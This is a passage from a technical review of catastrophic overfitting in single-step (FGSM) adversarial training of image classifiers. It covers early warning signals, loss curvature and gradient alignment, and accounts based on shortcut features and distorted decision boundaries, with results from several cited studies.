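The cosine is 1 when both attacks change the image in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. Pan measured it every 50 batches and found that it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy fell. This is the clearest advance warning anyone has found, but how early it appears is uncertain. Pan smoothed these curves, which spreads a sudden drop over neighbouring points. In the table, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last healthy checkpoint, at most 100 batches before the collapse.

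Some images lose their robustness earlier than others. Pan attacked the same 1,000 held-out images at every checkpoint, always from the same random starting points, and recorded when each image became vulnerable and stayed so for three checkpoints in a row. Of the images that were robust at the start, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These images started with smaller margins, where the margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The median starting margin was 1.02 for the early failures and 1.62 for the rest. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images themselves. However, tracking images by margin gave no earlier warning than tracking the average.

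After robustness collapses, the network still resists weak attacks. Its accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten steps made it misclassify most images. Because of this gradient masking, a multi-step attack with too few steps can give the highest robustness measurement just as the network loses its actual robustness.

### Monitoring a training run

Detecting a collapse requires an attack that is clearly stronger than the one used in training. Wong and colleagues' five-step PGD check was enough for their runs. Pan's three-step result suggests using more steps, though even a ten-step attack can miss a collapse.

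Pan and Yao's benchmark provides the evidence for that last point. ELLE, a later single-step method that penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack over three CIFAR-10 runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Those figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, the mean was 50.74% and the standard deviation 3.46 points, so none of the three runs can have scored below 46%. The benchmark also keeps the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which can favour a network whose gradients make PGD-10 less effective.

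Pan describes two such failures in runs of a more elaborate single-step method. In one, the selected checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy on held-out images under PGD-10 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the attack directions was 0.055, which would have revealed the failure. In the other run, both signals looked good to the end, with 59.2% accuracy and a cosine of 0.854, yet accuracy on test images under 50-step PGD was only 25.6%. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation distribution. But the two accuracies come from different attacks, so masking that defeats a 10-step attack but not a 50-step one could also explain the gap. Important runs need a final test with AutoAttack, even if the metrics logged during training look good.

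Signals recorded once per epoch give little advance warning of collapse. Pan looked for rising variance and rising correlation between successive values, which often precede abrupt transitions in other systems, and found them before only 3 of 11 collapses in the benchmark's logs. A widening gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is also unreliable, because gaps of 15 points occur in healthy runs too. In batch-level records from two seeds, the variance of the cosine rose at least 150-fold over the last 3,000 batches before collapse, or about eight epochs. That would be a much longer warning, but the cosine's final decline could produce much of the increase.

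Other measurements change when the collapse happens but do not predict it. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared a network's outputs on FGSM and PGD versions of the same image. The distance between the two outputs stayed small early in training and rose sharply at the collapse.

More frequent checks need not take much computation. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images once per epoch adds about a tenth to the computation of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The same amount of computation allows a check on one batch of 128 images every 50 training batches. An accuracy estimate from 128 images has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 30-point fall.

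### What makes a collapse more likely

**Radius and step size.** In plain FGSM these are the same setting, since the attack moves every pixel by the radius. With a random start they differ. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* trained RS-FGSM networks for 200 epochs and found that they collapsed at ε = 8/255 when the step was longer than the radius, and at ε = 16/255 when it was longer than half the radius. Both limits are a step of 8/255, so in these runs the absolute length of the step mattered more than its ratio to the radius. Stronger noise raises the limit, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM, which uses such noise, also collapses at larger radii.

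**Length of training.** Longer training lowers the largest radius and step size that avoid catastrophic overfitting. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM avoided collapse at a radius of 6/255 over 30 epochs, but over 200 epochs it collapsed above 5/255. RS-FGSM's recommended step size of 10/255 worked in Wong and colleagues' 30-epoch runs. When Rice, Wong and Kolter used the same step size for 200 epochs in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), training collapsed, and they had to reduce the step size to 7/255.

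The collapse does not come at a fixed epoch or a fixed fraction of the schedule. These are all plain FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Experiment | Planned epochs | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 30 | About epoch 23 |
| Pan | 100 | Epochs 19–21 |
| *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* | 200 | About epoch 13 |
| Xie and colleagues | 200 | About epoch 30 |

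Xie and colleagues' networks, trained with a random start, stayed robust until about epoch 180, while all 25 of Li and colleagues' RS-FGSM networks collapsed before epoch 70. The learning rate probably explains some of this variation. *Subspace Adversarial Training* compared two learning rates and found that the smaller one helped, although training eventually collapsed with both.

**Dataset.** Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the training methods they compared performed about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, but only up to 4/255 on SVHN, even though SVHN's digits are easier to classify than CIFAR-10's photographs. Pan and Yao conclude that training tends to become less stable on harder datasets, but their results are mixed. From CIFAR-10 to Tiny-ImageNet, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.30 to 3.77 points for plain FGSM but fell from 5.33 to 0.67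 points for RS-FGSM.

**Random seed.** When a method is near the limit of the settings it can handle, the random seed can determine whether training collapses. Pan's more elaborate method collapsed with two of four seeds on CIFAR-10. Adding extra measurements during training changed which seeds collapsed, because the measurements used up random numbers. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a setting is safe.

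A small spread between seeds can also make an unstable method look stable. Plain FGSM has a standard deviation of 0.30 points on CIFAR-10, but it collapsed with every seed when Pan retrained it under the same protocol. The collapse doesn't show in the benchmark's results because the benchmark averages the weights during training and keeps each run's best checkpoint.

### How it differs from robust overfitting

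Robust accuracy can also decline late in training without any collapse, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. They trained a large network with PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by epoch 200.

Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting differ in whether testing on training images can reveal them. In robust overfitting, as in ordinary overfitting, the network keeps improving on images it has seen and gets worse on new ones, here in its resistance to the training attack, so testing on training images cannot reveal the problem. In catastrophic overfitting, a stronger attack succeeds on the training images too, which is why Wong and colleagues could detect it with a single training batch.

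Each can also occur without the other, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. With the shorter step of 7/255, Rice and colleagues' RS-FGSM network never collapsed, but its robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that prevented collapse for 200 epochs, but test robustness was still slightly lower when they trained for more than 30.

The proposed causes also differ. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to networks memorising their training labels, which is unrelated to the number of attack steps. But *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) finds that robust overfitting also becomes dominant when the radius is large, so a large radius does not distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting.

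The size of the decline doesn't reliably identify catastrophic overfitting either. When Rice and colleagues continued PGD training of an already robust network on ImageNet at 4/255, its robust accuracy fell from a best of 37.3% to an average of 14.5% at the end, with large swings between epochs.

### Early stopping and its price

The simplest response to either failure is to use a checkpoint saved before the decline. This has little downside for robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint had 8.2 points more robust accuracy than the final network and only half a point less clean accuracy.

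Using early stopping against catastrophic overfitting leaves accuracy well below that of PGD training. Wong and colleagues' early-stopped FGSM networks reached 38.86% robust and 71.14% clean accuracy, both more than 11 points below their PGD-7 network.

Stopping training at the collapse hurts performance because the collapse comes too early. The stopped runs took 7.89 minutes on average and the full runs 12.37, which puts the stop near epoch 19 of 30. On the cyclic schedule, the learning rate was then still at about three-quarters of its maximum, so the network missed the final epochs of small updates in which it would have settled. Robust overfitting begins later, after the learning rate has dropped and most of the learning is done.

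Plain FGSM networks rarely recover from a collapse unaided, so continuing the run seldom helps unless something first restores the network, such as the few batches of PGD that Li and colleagues use. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average, but this does not save plain FGSM training because the average drifts with the weights.

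## Loss of local linearity as an explanation

After a collapse, FGSM and PGD change an image in unrelated directions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced this to the loss around each image, and argued that training fails when the loss stops being close to linear inside the box. Later measurements support this description of a collapsed network, but leave more doubt about whether the nonlinearity causes the collapse and about what causes the nonlinearity.

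### When one gradient is enough

The straight-line approximation is the start of a Taylor expansion, and the next term measures curvature:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here g is the gradient at the image and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's version omits the factor ½, which does not affect their argument. FGSM makes the middle term as large as possible and ignores the last one. The Hessian also determines how much the gradient changes between x and x + δ, since the gradient at x + δ is approximately g + Hδ. If the gradient barely changes inside the box, the last term is small and the corner FGSM picks has the highest loss in the box or close to it, but if the gradient changes a lot, the last term can cancel the entire increase from the middle term.

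Suppose that moving every pixel t brightness levels in the FGSM direction changes the loss by 0.06t − 0.01t². The loss peaks at t = 3, 0.09 above its value on the clean image, and returns to that value at t = 6. The linear approximation predicts that a full step of eight levels will raise the loss by 0.48, but the step lowers it by 0.16, so the network trains on an image that is easier than the clean one. PGD avoids most of this error by taking shorter steps and computing a new gradient after each one. In a step one-tenth as long, the curvature term is one-hundredth as large.

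FGSM is still exact when the gradient varies, as long as no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the box, because the loss then keeps rising as each pixel moves towards its FGSM value. In the three-pixel cat classifier, for example, the logistic loss is curved, so the size of the gradient varies from point to point, but its direction stays the same. A useful measure of linearity for FGSM should therefore compare the directions of gradients and ignore their sizes.

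### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measure does this. Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta\sim\mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient alignment equals 1 if the loss is linear in the box and is close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. Computing it takes two gradients per image and no PGD attack.

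In their plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, gradient alignment was 0.85 at the random initial weights and 0.95 shortly before the collapse. Within an epoch it fell to 0.05, which means the angle between the gradients grew from about 18 to about 87 degrees. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time, and the two measures were highly correlated in all their experiments. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, where plain FGSM did not collapse, alignment declined gradually over the epochs, as it does in PGD training on CIFAR-10. When RS-FGSM collapsed on ImageNet at 6/255, alignment and PGD accuracy fell together.

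Local linearity also helps to explain why N-FGSM succeeds, which perturbation length could not. *Make Some Noise* (2022), which introduced the method, plotted the loss around a test image along the FGSM direction and a random direction. The surface was highly non-linear for the collapsed FGSM and RS-FGSM networks and very linear for the N-FGSM network. The paper argues that suitable noise during training stops loss peaks from forming close to the clean image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues meant their random step only to escape such peaks.

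### A network with four filters

To see what makes a network non-linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had a single convolutional layer with four filters, followed by a fully connected layer. Each filter is a grid of weights, here covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, that moves across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

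Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network with few weights. One such network, trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255, collapsed around epoch 6. Its PGD accuracy and gradient alignment fell together, and its PGD loss rose about tenfold while its FGSM loss fell.

After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector. The standard version multiplies the centre pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours. The result is zero on an evenly coloured patch and large at an edge. The filter also amplifies noise. If the noise in the five pixels is independent, its standard deviation in the output is √(4² + 4 × 1²) ≈ 4.5 times that in a single pixel. A filter that averages nine pixels would cut the noise to a third.

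On clean images, the learned filter's output plus the bias was mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off. Random noise within the box switched nearly half of them on. The filter kept its pattern until the end of training, while its weights and outgoing weights grew much larger than those of the other three filters. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

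For a network with only one filter, the effect of the noise on alignment has a simple formula. Divide the image into k patches that do not overlap, and let u_i be the outgoing weight for patch i. Let a_i be 1 if the filter's ReLU is on for that patch of the clean image and 0 if it is off, and let a′_i be the same for the noisy image. A patch whose ReLU is on contributes u_i times the filter to the gradient, at its own position in the image. A patch whose ReLU is off contributes nothing. The filter itself then cancels out of the cosine:

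$$\cos = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i^2\, a_i\, a'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i^2\, a_i}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i^2\, a'_i}}$$

If all the outgoing weights have the same size, the cosine depends only on the numbers of active patches. Suppose 2 patches are active on the clean image and 50 on the noisy image, with 1 active on both. The cosine is 1/√(2 × 50) = 1/√100 = 0.1. A filter that noise hardly affects might have 50 active patches on each image, with 47 active on both, which gives a cosine of 47/50 = 0.94.

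The same example shows why FGSM fails. The gradient at the clean image is zero outside the two active patches, so FGSM changes only those two, even though small changes elsewhere could activate dozens more. A gradient taken at a noisy point would be nonzero on many of those other patches. The formula also shows that the size of a filter's weights makes no difference when the network has only one filter. It did matter in the four-filter network, because the edge detector's large weights let it dominate the gradient.

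Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, but sensitivity to fine detail seems to play some part. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 images without their high-frequency components, which carry the fine detail. FGSM training then reached 47.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 instead of 0.0%. It still collapsed at 16/255, so fine detail cannot be the whole cause.

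Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for a structure larger than a filter, and argue that a collapsed network contains one pathway that responds to the FGSM perturbation and another that responds to the image. In a ResNet-18 trained at 16/255, the distributions of perturbations for different classes were clearly different before the collapse and overlapped afterwards. Zhao and colleagues infer that the perturbation pathway had come to dominate the gradient. This evidence concerns the behaviour of the whole network, and the four-filter network is still the only case in which removing one identified component restored linearity.

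### Why training starts out well

FGSM training works at first because a network with random weights is already close to linear within the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a version of this for single-layer convolutional networks. They assumed independent, normally distributed weights, zero biases, and image patches with at least two pixel values, each uniform between 0 and 1. As the numbers of patches and filters grow, the gradient alignment approaches a limit no smaller than

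$$\max\left\{\,1-\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{w,z}\!\left[e^{-\langle w/\|w\|_2,\;z\rangle^2/\varepsilon^2}\right]^{1/2},\;\; 0.5\right\}$$

where w is a filter and z a patch. The inner product in the exponent is the filter's response to the patch, rescaled so that the size of the filter doesn't matter. If responses are usually much larger than ε, the exponential is close to zero and the bound is close to 1.

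Noise can change the direction of such a network's gradient only by switching ReLUs on or off, and a random filter's response is seldom close enough to zero for noise to do this. Under the lemma's assumptions, the rescaled response has a root-mean-square size of 1/√3, and uniform noise within the box shifts it by a root-mean-square amount of ε/√3. The response is therefore typically 1/ε times as large as the shift, or about 32 times at ε = 8/255. The lower bound of 0.5 holds at any radius because the noise is symmetric and leaves an active ReLU on at least half the time.

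The actual alignment is higher than the lower bound. Using patches the same size as those in the four-filter network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that both values lay between 0.7 and 1.0 for radii up to 0.1, or about 25/255. After catastrophic overfitting, the four-filter network's alignment was only about 0.1. An edge detector lacks the margin that protects random filters, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar and their contributions to its output nearly cancel.

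The lemma explains why FGSM training does not fail from the first batch and why the network can become robust before catastrophic overfitting. However, it covers only the initial weights, so it does not explain why alignment would later fall or give a minimum time before it does.

### Later measurements of curvature

*SORA* relates the cosine between gradients to the Hessian. For a small step α in a direction v,

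$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\,\nabla_x L(x+\alpha v)\big)\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_{\perp g}\|_2^2, \qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\|g\|_2}$$

where h_⊥g is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient g. The step changes the gradient by αHv. The part of this change that is parallel to g makes the gradient longer or shorter, and only the perpendicular part turns it. The approximation holds for small turns, so it describes a healthy network better than a collapsed one.

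When the step is random noise, the formula shows that gradient alignment measures average curvature over random directions. *SORA* also tracks curvature along the attack, using the cosine between the gradient that produced the adversarial example and the gradient at the finished example, nearly all of which training already computes. In a healthy network, this cosine was often lower than gradient alignment because the loss curves more in adversarial directions. The gap disappeared at the collapse, so the loss had become strongly curved in almost every direction. In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, both cosines began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825.

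Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the most curved direction, and averaged it over 100 training images. Curvature first climbed steeply in both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but exploded under FGSM as the network collapsed. The same pattern appeared on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on a version in which they added a class-specific pattern to every image. On the modified images, the FGSM network ended with 100 times the curvature of the PGD network.

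*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* used a different indicator, the number of iterations the DeepFool attack needs. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves towards the nearest decision boundary, so one iteration is enough if the boundary is flat. The count rose quickly over the same batches in which PGD accuracy fell to zero, before the input gradients grew.

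Images with relatively large gradients are still the most vulnerable. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 images into groups by gradient size and trained with RS-FGSM. The group with the largest gradients collapsed first, and the loss around those images peaked in the middle of the box, as in the quadratic example above. The loss around the images with the smallest gradients was less distorted.

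How the gradient is distributed over the pixels also matters, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount. If the gradient is spread evenly, the FGSM step points in nearly the same direction as the gradient. If 30 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image carry almost the whole gradient in equal shares, the cosine between the step and the gradient is only √(30/3,072) ≈ 0.1. Most of the step then goes to pixels whose gradients are close to zero and can easily change sign. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) connects catastrophic overfitting with the participation ratio, a measure of how many components a vector is effectively spread over.

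### Cause or symptom

The collapse itself nearly guarantees some of this evidence. In a collapsed network, PGD finds high-loss points that FGSM misses. FGSM would have found the worst point if the loss were linear, so the loss must be non-linear after a collapse. Low gradient alignment at that moment is largely another description of the failure. The loss is also non-linear in random directions, which is a separate finding, but it does not settle whether the non-linearity or the collapse came first.

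The timing partly supports a causal role. The cosines in *SORA*'s run fell before the accuracies separated, as did the cosine between the attack directions in Pan's runs. However, a cosine can reflect a gradual change sooner than accuracy, which changes only when images cross a decision boundary. The first phase of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' curvature measurements is better evidence. Curvature rose before the collapse, and it also rose in PGD training, which never collapsed, so the initial rise cannot be a side effect of a failed attack.

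Experiments that suppress the bending are even more informative. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign, a penalty on misaligned gradients, to FGSM training, and it prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If misalignment were only a symptom, removing it should not have prevented the collapse. The penalty failed on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples. *SORA* tried five penalty strengths there, and the best of the resulting networks had only 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10. But another of the five classified just 9.87% of clean images correctly, no better than guessing among the nine classes, so it had not learned the task. PathMNIST is therefore a fair test of GradAlign as a remedy, but a poor test of whether loss of local linearity explains the collapse.

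The results suggest a feedback loop in which non-linearity makes FGSM fail, and that failure makes the loss more non-linear. When the loss begins to curve, PGD still finds the high points inside the box, and training on them flattens the loss again. FGSM steps over those points. Once the curvature is strong enough, FGSM's examples become harmless, so training no longer corrects the curvature and it keeps growing. This explains why the collapse is fast and why plain FGSM training rarely recovers, but something else has to start the curvature.

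*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* left that question open in 2021. *ZeroGrad* (2021) proposed an answer based on pixels with tiny input gradients. FGSM moves these pixels by the full ε, so if a slight change in the weights flips a gradient's sign, the pixel moves from one edge of the ε-box to the other. *ZeroGrad* argues that such gradients can produce large weight updates even near a local optimum, which would make the collapse sudden and late. But some runs collapse early. One collapsed around epoch 13 of 200, when the learning rate was still at its initial value and the network was unlikely to be near an optimum.

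Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also concluded that earlier work had not identified what makes the network strongly non-linear. They attribute the first rise in curvature to the data, arguing that a network becomes more non-linear when it has to combine different kinds of features to be robust. When they removed the overlap between the patterns they had added to images and the original content, curvature stayed low and no collapse occurred. Pan instead attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that barely affects the training loss, in which case the network need not benefit from becoming non-linear.

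## Shortcut features and distorted decision boundaries as explanations

When the loss surface is strongly curved, a long step can increase the loss less than a short one. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that collapsed networks often classify an image correctly after the full FGSM step but wrongly after a shorter step in the same direction. They called this decision boundary distortion and based a remedy on it. Later researchers looked for its cause in the training images or in the perturbations.

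### Errors that the full step misses

Suppose a two-class network's loss on an image is 0.3 + 0.04t(8 − t) after every pixel moves t brightness levels in the FGSM direction. The loss is 0.30 on the clean image, peaks at 0.94 when t = 4, and returns to 0.30 when t = 8. With two classes, the network misclassifies the image whenever the loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69, which happens for every t between about 1.5 and 6.5. FGSM at 8/255 trains only on the image at t = 8, which the network classifies correctly, so this training does nothing to remove the errors at smaller steps.

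Kim and colleagues looked for such pockets during 200 epochs of RS-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They took the images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full FGSM step, tested 100 points along the step, and measured the share of images with at least one error. The share rose at epoch 22, when accuracy under seven-step PGD fell. It fell at epoch 45, when robustness returned, and rose again after about epoch 71, when the network lost robustness for good. Networks trained with multi-step attacks had no such pockets at any time during training.

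The pockets therefore appeared and disappeared with the collapse, which is stronger evidence than if the two had coincided only once. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) independently found the same distortion in an FGSM-trained network.

### Testing intermediate steps

The remedy proposed by Kim and colleagues computes an RS-FGSM perturbation, tests c evenly spaced points between the clean image and the fully perturbed one, and trains on the misclassified point nearest the clean image. If the network classifies every point correctly, the method uses the full perturbation. If the network already misclassifies the random starting point, it uses the clean image. Perturbations are therefore small early in training and grow as the network improves.

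With c = 4, the method would test the example above at two, four, six and eight levels. It would train on the point at two levels, where the loss is 0.78, even though the loss is higher at four. The method picks the smallest of these steps that causes an error, which is not necessarily the one with the highest loss.

Each test needs only a forward pass. Counting forward and backward passes separately, the method uses c + 4 passes per batch and two-step PGD uses six. At c = 3 the method needs one more pass than PGD-2 but still took less time, partly because testing a point does not require storing anything for a backward pass. All the CIFAR-10 runs lasted 200 epochs at 8/255:

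| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.5% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Intermediate steps, c = 3 | 87.7% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 83.9% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The method prevented the collapse, but PGD-2 was more robust and took 36 minutes longer to train. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached 7.8% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 10.3% for PGD-2 and 0.0% for RS-FGSM. Robust overfitting probably lowered most of these scores. The networks trained with intermediate steps and with multi-step attacks resisted seven-step PGD almost perfectly on training images. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* reports that Kim and colleagues' method benefits from training at larger radii but is less robust than the paper's own method.

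Kim and colleagues' method often takes short steps, but shorter perturbations alone do not explain its success. When they trained a network with RS-FGSM and set the radius in each epoch to the average size of their method's perturbations, the network still showed catastrophic overfitting. The step size therefore has to suit each image.

These experiments change the training attack and show that covering perturbations shorter than the full step is enough to prevent the collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute the pockets of misclassified points inside the step to the fixed length of the FGSM step, but that length is also fixed in runs that never collapse. Their explanation therefore can't be used to predict which datasets will lead to collapse, or at what radius.

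### Adding a shortcut to the images

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suspected that the images themselves were part of the cause. Ordinary training relies on features that are easy to learn but that an attacker can easily change, and robust classification needs features that are harder to learn. A collapse might be a way for the network to go back to the easy ones. Nobody can separate the two kinds of features in real photographs, so the researchers added an easy feature of known strength to every image and watched what FGSM training did:

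$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

Here v(y) is a fixed pattern for class y, in which every pixel value is +1 or −1. The researchers made the patterns from low-frequency waves, which overlap strongly with the content of natural images. At β = 8/255, the pattern raises or lowers every pixel value by eight brightness levels. A network could learn to predict the label from the pattern alone.

Whether that would be robust depends on β. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues worked this out for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with a pattern yβu along a single direction u of length 1. They limited the attacker to perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε. A classifier that looks only at the pattern computes

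$$u^\top\tilde{x} = u^\top x + y\beta$$

and predicts the sign. The photograph contributes u·x, which may point towards the wrong class but has size at most γ. The score therefore has a margin of at least β − γ, and the attacker can reduce it by at most ε. The classifier is guaranteed to be robust if

$$\beta \ge \varepsilon + \gamma$$

Suppose γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. A pattern of strength 0.35 is enough to classify every clean image, but it guarantees robustness only up to a radius of 0.25. To resist attacks of radius 0.3, the network may also have to use the photograph itself.

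### Three regimes

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with plain FGSM for 30 epochs at many values of β. At radii of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on ordinary CIFAR-10 did not collapse. With added patterns, the outcome depended on their strength:

| Strength of the pattern | What the final network used | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| β much smaller than ε | The photograph | About the same as on ordinary CIFAR-10 |
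| β close to ε | The pattern | 0%, after a collapse |
| β much larger than ε | The pattern | High |

No strength caused a collapse at 2/255, while most did at 8/255, where training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images already collapses. The middle row of the table is the important result because changing only the data caused a collapse at a previously safe radius.

Besides CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced collapses on SVHN, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each time at a radius where the unmodified data caused none. Random patterns worked as well as smooth ones. On the ImageNet subset, even 50-step PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack revealed that the network was not robust.

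GradAlign and N-FGSM prevented the induced collapse, although some values of β required stronger settings than usual. Their success against both the natural and the induced collapse suggests that the two failures are related.

### Which features each training method uses

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers set β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255 and tested each network on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test images: one with the correct patterns, one with no patterns, and one with patterns belonging to other classes. A network that relies only on the pattern should do well on the first version and fail on the other two, while one that relies only on the photograph should score the same on all three.

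With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was almost perfect on images with the correct patterns, at chance on images without patterns, and close to 0% on images with the wrong patterns, so it had learned only the patterns. The PGD-trained network did best with correct patterns and lost accuracy with wrong ones, but it stayed above chance without patterns, so it used both the patterns and the rest of the image.

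FGSM training first produced a network like the PGD-trained one. At the collapse, around epoch 8, its accuracy fell on images with missing or wrong patterns but stayed high on images with correct patterns. From then on, it behaved like the ordinarily trained network.

The FGSM perturbations also changed. Before the collapse, they partly lined up with the added patterns, which made sense as an attack because the network relied on those patterns. Afterwards, they lined up with the patterns no better than random vectors and consisted mostly of fine detail. The network now depended entirely on the patterns, but the gradient no longer pointed the attack towards them.

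### Why combining features could cause the collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed this sequence:

1. To resist the attack, the network has to combine the easy pattern with harder features from the photograph.
2. Combining them makes the network more non-linear.
3. Once the loss is curved enough, FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations. Training then no longer rewards robustness, and the network returns to using the easy pattern alone.

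Their curvature measurements fit this sequence. Curvature rose at first under both FGSM and PGD, then exploded only under FGSM. The effect of β also fits. At ε = 6/255, curvature rose and then levelled off with a weak pattern (β = 2/255), rose little with a strong one (β = 20/255), and exploded only at β = 8/255, where the network needed both kinds of feature.

To test how much information about the photographs the networks had extracted, they also trained a simple linear classifier to recognise the original images from the output of each network's second-to-last layer. During PGD training, this classifier's accuracy rose along with curvature. During FGSM training, it rose at a similar rate until the collapse and then declined, while curvature stayed high. Curvature is therefore linked to learning from the photograph only while the attack still works.

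A control experiment supports the second step. Before adding the patterns, the researchers removed everything in each photograph that overlapped with them. This sets γ to zero in the formula above, so the pattern alone is enough once β reaches ε. The network no longer had to combine features, and none of the tested combinations of β and ε caused a collapse.

They also proved that robustness can require a more complex classifier. For any k, they constructed a dataset that linear classifiers can learn accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, but it combines the linear feature with a rule that no polynomial of degree less than k can represent. The proof does not establish whether photographs resemble these datasets.

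### From added patterns to natural images

These experiments are the best evidence that the data can cause a collapse, because the researchers changed the data directly. They show that a moderately strong shortcut is enough to cause one. Training on ordinary CIFAR-10 collapses at 8/255 without an added pattern, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that natural features are the most likely cause there too. They base this conclusion on similar curvature in the two cases and on experiments that remove features from natural images.

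In the removal experiments, filtering fine detail out of the images prevented the collapse only at the smaller of two radii. The researchers saw the same pattern with a network designed by Grabinski and others, which filters out fine detail whenever it downsamples its feature maps. This network reached 45.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 0.0% at 16/255. Fine detail may act as the shortcut at the smaller radius, but nobody has identified the features responsible at the larger one.

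Researchers therefore cannot yet use this account to predict when a natural dataset will cause a collapse. They would need to know which natural features are easy, how strong they are and how they overlap with the rest of the image. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues think that separating robust from non-robust features is as hard as solving adversarial robustness.

The size of the input gradient is a cruder guide. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* found that networks trained on the CIFAR-10 images with the largest gradients collapsed first. Gradient size therefore helps rank images by risk, but it doesn't give a safe step size for a new dataset, and measuring it requires a trained network.

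### Networks that read their own perturbations

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the perturbations after the collapse as meaningless, but He, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the network learns to use label information in them. FGSM computes its perturbation from both the label and the network's weights, so the perturbation can contain information about the label in a form that this particular network can detect. They called this self-fitting. It resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had seen on ImageNet.

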